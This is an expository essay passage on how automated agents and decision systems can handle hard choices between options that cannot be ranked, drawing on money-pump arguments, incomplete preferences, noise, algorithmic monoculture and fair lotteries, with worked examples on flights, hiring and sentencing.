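Suppose a self-driving car compares paths ten times a second and finds one comparison in a thousand hard. If it asked its passenger to decide each hard one, it would interrupt them 36 times an hour, and each time the moment to act would pass before the passenger understood the question.

Volume is easier to deal with when decisions can wait. An office that handles 1,000 benefit claims a day and flags 5 percent as hard needs about 17 hours of staff time a day if each flagged claim takes 20 minutes, which two or three people could cover. A platform that moderates 10 million posts a day and flags only 1 percent would need more than 3,300 hours a day, even at two minutes per post. It could hire over 400 reviewers to work eight-hour shifts, but they would be under great pressure to approve whatever the system suggested.

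Waiting can also be worse than either option. A fare may expire while the user is asleep, and a donated organ deteriorates. Any system that hands cases over to people therefore needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. A car might slow down, and a weapon should not attack. A user booking a flight could approve a fallback in advance, such as taking the cheaper flight.

The best response depends mainly on what is at stake, how long the decision can wait, and whether anyone can undo it:

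| Hard choice | Stakes | Time | Can people undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two flights with free cancellation | Low | Hours | Yes | Pick one, say so, and mention the other |
| Two flights without refunds | Moderate | Minutes or hours | Not without losing money | Ask the user, with a fallback they approved earlier |
| How much room to leave a cyclist | High if there is a crash | Fractions of a second | Not a crash | Follow a rule that people set and tested beforehand |
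| One organ for two patients on a par | Very high | Hours | No | Let doctors check the claims, then use a lottery if the rules provide for one |
| A planned strike in a city | Very high | Hours or days | No | Leave it to a commander, and don't attack if nobody answers |
| A long prison sentence | Very high | Weeks or months | Only the part not yet served | Leave it to a judge, who explains the decision |
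| Law or the clarinet | High for the chooser | Months | Partly | Give the chooser information and let them commit |

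## Deciding the same kind of case thousands of times

Picking one of two acceptable trips is a sensible way to settle a hard choice once. But if each person faces such a choice once a year, an agent with a million users faces one about twice a minute. Its later picks can undo earlier ones and leave a user worse off. A harmless way of breaking ties can also become a policy under which the same kind of person loses every time.

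### Trading down in small steps

Section 2 showed how two coin tosses can leave an agent with a worse job than one it turned down. The same can happen with trips. Suppose an agent can't rank Lisbon against Barcelona for its user, and adding $20 to either option wouldn't change that. It swaps a Lisbon booking with a $20 voucher (A+) for Barcelona (B), then swaps Barcelona for Lisbon without the voucher (A).

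The loss can grow past $20. Suppose an airline offers one swap a day, the agent tosses a fair coin each time, and each pair of swaps, to Barcelona and back, costs another $20. The agent always compares trips about $20 apart, so the choice never gets easier, and it loses $5 a day on average, or about $1,800 a year.

Philosophers call such a series of offers a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses them to argue that rational preferences must satisfy Completeness. The series above doesn't prove this, because the agent is free to refuse the second swap and keep Barcelona, in which case the airline has merely exchanged one trip for another. So Gustafsson constructs a series in which a careful agent has to accept a loss. The agent starts with a Lisbon trip and knows all the offers in advance. It gets each new offer only if it refuses the one before.

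| Offer | What the agent gets if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon, minus $10 |
| 2 | Lisbon, minus $20 |
| 3 | Barcelona |
| 4 | Barcelona, minus $10 |

Refusing all four keeps Lisbon for free. But the agent reasons backwards from the end:

- At offer 4, it would be choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona minus $10, and could go either way.
- At offer 3, refusing might therefore lead to Barcelona minus $10, and it can't lead to anything better than Barcelona. A careful agent accepts.
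- At offer 2, the choice is really between Lisbon minus $20 and Barcelona, and could go either way.
- At offer 1, refusing might therefore cost $20, and it can't lead to anything better than Lisbon minus $10. A careful agent accepts.

The agent has paid $10 for a trip it already had. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could combine many such series, so that the agent would pay a large sum at the start to avoid them.

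The argument's weak point is the claim that the agent "could go either way" at offer 4. If the agent knows it will keep Lisbon, it can safely refuse every offer.

### Remembering what it passed up

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) proposes giving the agent this assurance through a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for B will then refuse A, because A is worse than A+.

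The policy never makes such an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent gave up A+ and now has to choose between X and Y. The policy rules out X because X is worse than A+. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A+, and an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't have given up A+.

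Real agents often can't see what is coming. The airline might cancel the Barcelona flight and offer only Lisbon without the voucher or Lisbon minus $50. Both are worse than A+, so the policy taken literally would rule out every option. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses a less strict rule, under which the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable now and uses its memory only to choose among them. The article proves that, under fairly general conditions, an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss, even when it is uncertain about the future. The proof is a reply to *Why Not Subagents*, in which Wentworth and Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead an agent to choose a course worse than another it could have taken.

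Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate, and grants that this would block the argument for Completeness if rationality required sticking to the plan. But it is unclear why deviating would be irrational. Suppose the agent has planned to keep Lisbon and reaches offer 4. It rejected the plan to end up with Barcelona minus $10 only because it could have had Barcelona for free. That offer is gone, so it is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a film you aren't enjoying.

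The objection shows that deviating may not be irrational, but a designer only needs an agent that doesn't deviate. The comparison with sunk costs is also a little unfair, because someone who sits through a bad film does something they would otherwise think worse, while the agent uses the past to decide only when its preferences don't settle the choice.

Depending on history does have practical drawbacks. Two users with the same booking and the same offer may get different answers because one of them passed up a voucher last week. If two copies of the agent handle a booking without sharing their records, the airline can again extract money from them.

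The agent ends up acting partly as if its ranking were complete. Once it has given up A+ for B, it will always refuse A, so an observer might conclude that it prefers Barcelona to Lisbon. But if the airline offers Lisbon with a $25 voucher, the agent could still choose either city. The better the Lisbon offers it has passed up, the more Lisbon offers it will refuse later, so a long history of swaps can fill in much of the ranking, and early arbitrary picks determine how.

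*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. The paper also shows that when the agent faces choices it hadn't anticipated, its ranking never becomes complete in practice, however many choices it makes. This is reassuring, but the agent's recent behaviour may still look to its user like a settled preference. An agent that should tell its user about hard choices therefore has to consult its stored comparisons.

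Separate choices can waste money too, even when no option replaces another. Suppose that in the spring the user can have either a trip to Lisbon and $20 or a trip to Barcelona, and the agent picks Barcelona. In the autumn the choice is between Barcelona with $20 and Lisbon, and the agent picks Lisbon. The opposite choices would have given the user the same two trips and $40.

### Money in one of two boxes

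Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raised a related puzzle about a single choice. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes it with two closed boxes, one larger than the other. A coin toss decided which box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. You can't rank the holidays, even if one came with an extra $20. Someone now adds $20 to the larger box, and the puzzle is whether you have to take that box.

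Doody shows that four plausible principles can't all be true:

- *Neutrality*: if two options offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, you should be indifferent between them.
- *Strict dominance*: if one option gives you something you prefer however the coin landed, you should prefer that option.
- *Sensitivity to sweetening*: if you are indifferent between two options, anything you prefer to one of them you should also prefer to the other.
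- *Never worse*: if, however the coin landed, you wouldn't prefer what the second option gives you to what the first gives you, you don't have to prefer the second option.

Neutrality makes you indifferent between the boxes before the $20 is added. The money improves the larger box, so you should now prefer that box. But your choice is either between skiing with $20 and the beach, or between the beach with $20 and skiing, and you have no preference in either case. By the last principle, you may take either box.

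Hare cautiously favours taking the money, because every reason to choose the box without the $20 is also a reason to choose the box with it, and the $20 is an additional reason. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), also favours taking it. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend a principle similar to "never worse", which permits either box.

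The natural argument for permitting either is that you know you wouldn't prefer the larger box if you could see inside, so you needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that you can't always copy the attitudes of your better-informed self. Suppose both boxes contain the skiing holiday and one also contains $20, but you don't know which. You know you would prefer one box if you could see inside, yet you should be indifferent until then.

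They also offer a direct argument for neutrality, the principle on which the case for the money depends. Imagine a draw with three equally likely tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second gamble | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third gamble | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth gamble | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that the poison and a fruit have swapped tickets. Fruit is better than poison in every way, so the comparison is easy and you shouldn't care which ticket brings which. You should therefore be indifferent between the first gamble and the fourth. Both give poison on ticket 3, so we can ignore that ticket. One gamble then gives an apple on ticket 1 and an orange on ticket 2, and the other gives the reverse. You should be indifferent between those too, even if you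 can't rank apples against oranges. The same goes for the holidays in the boxes, so the $20 should decide.

Someone who rejects neutrality could reject the swaps too, and Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge the worry that the argument assumes most of its conclusion. But repetition makes that conclusion hard to resist. Over 1,000 rounds, someone who always takes the larger box can expect about 500 holidays of each kind and gets $20,000, while someone who always takes the other box can expect the same mix of holidays but gets no money.

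A designer choosing a policy is in much the same position, because the designer has not yet seen the cases. If two ways of breaking ties give every user the same chance of Lisbon and the same chance of Barcelona, but one costs a dollar less per trip, the designer should choose the cheaper one. This requires less than the argument from consistent prices does, because nobody has to say how much a trip to Lisbon is worth compared with a trip to Barcelona.

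### When variation is error

Most of a system's hard cases involve different people, so one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. Human deciders would settle those cases in different ways, and the disagreement that software removes isn't necessarily a defect.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case for this in *Noise* (2021). They define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. Such errors don't cancel out, because a price that is too high loses a customer and one that is too low loses money. When there is a correct answer,

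average squared error = bias² + noise².

If an office's estimates are 3 points too high on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4, the average squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Making everyone give the same estimate would cut it to 9, though the bias would remain.

The formula measures errors from a correct answer, and a hard choice doesn't have one. If two officials choose different permissible options, neither has made an error. But nobody knows exactly which cases are hard. The variation in people's answers about kidneys, for instance, comes from carelessness and disagreement as well as hard choices. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also object that noise is unfair, because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be free. That objection applies even when both sentences are permissible.

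### When uniformity shuts the same people out

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong anyone merely by being arbitrary. If one employer rejects an applicant for a poor reason, the applicant can apply to another. But if all employers use the same software, the same quirk can exclude that applicant from a large part of the job market.

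Researchers have since found overlapping failures in real systems. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems for text, images and speech, and found that some people's inputs were misclassified by every available system. Improvements to a single system mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. These studies measured mistakes rather than hard choices, but they make it less likely that buying software from different companies is enough to make the decisions independent.

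To see who loses under each approach, suppose 1,000 pairs of people apply to the same five employers. Each employer can interview one person from each pair. In every pair, one person has more experience and the other has better training, and the choice between them is hard. The human managers decide independently and favour experience 60 percent of the time.

| How employers decide | Lose at one employer: experienced, trained | Get no interview at any of the five: experienced, trained |
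|---|---|---|
| One shared rule that favours experience | 0, 1,000 | 0, 1,000 |
| Different human managers | 400, 600 | 10, 78 |
| A separate lottery at each employer | 500, 500 | 31, 31 |

The figures for managers and lotteries are averages. Each employer turns down 1,000 people under every approach, so no approach creates more interviews. The approaches differ in who misses out and how often. Under the shared rule, every employer turns down every trained applicant, although none of these applicants has a weaker claim.

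Human variation protects applicants less when managers share a habit. If managers favoured experience 90 percent of the time, 590 of the trained applicants would get no interview. A lottery can also fail if all five employers reuse the same draw, because half the applicants would then get no interview. Employers could also use different fixed rules. If three favour experience and two favour training, everyone gets at least two interviews, and each employer still treats its own applicants consistently.

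Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that a lottery often takes better account of everyone's claims to a scarce good than a fixed ranking does. A lottery gives a chance to someone who would always rank just below the cutoff, and its odds can reflect how strong each person's claim is.

The main risk of a lottery is using it in cases that aren't hard. Suppose that one applicant was actually better in each of 200 of the 1,000 pairs, and the fixed rule would have picked the better applicant in 160 of them. An even lottery would pick the better applicant in only about 100. So an employer should draw lots only after checking carefully whether one candidate is better, and a system that can't tell which choices are hard is poorly suited to decide when to use a lottery.

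### Whether like cases need the same answer

Suppose a court can't rank a short prison term against a long period of supervision for a certain kind of offence. If it sends Jones to prison and puts Smith under supervision, and their cases are alike in every relevant way, Jones can fairly ask why. Replying that both sentences were permissible explains why Jones's sentence wasn't wrong, but not why it differed from Smith's. The court could have given both supervision without taking anything from anyone. Treating like cases alike therefore requires the court to choose one sentence for both, even though either would have been acceptable. The court can still change its policy later, as long as it does so openly.

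Scarce goods are different because equal claimants can't all get the same result. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. On Gustafsson's account, Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Equal treatment here means an equal chance, so a fixed rule that always favoured Abigail would be consistent but unfair to Benjamin.

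If the mother has a treat to give every week, taking turns is better than tossing a coin. Over ten weeks of coin tosses, one of the two children will get at least eight treats about one time in nine, while taking turns gives each child five. A system that meets the same people repeatedly can approximate taking turns by improving the odds of those who lost earlier draws, but it has to record who lost. When most applicants appear only once, the closest it can get to taking turns is a separate draw for each case.
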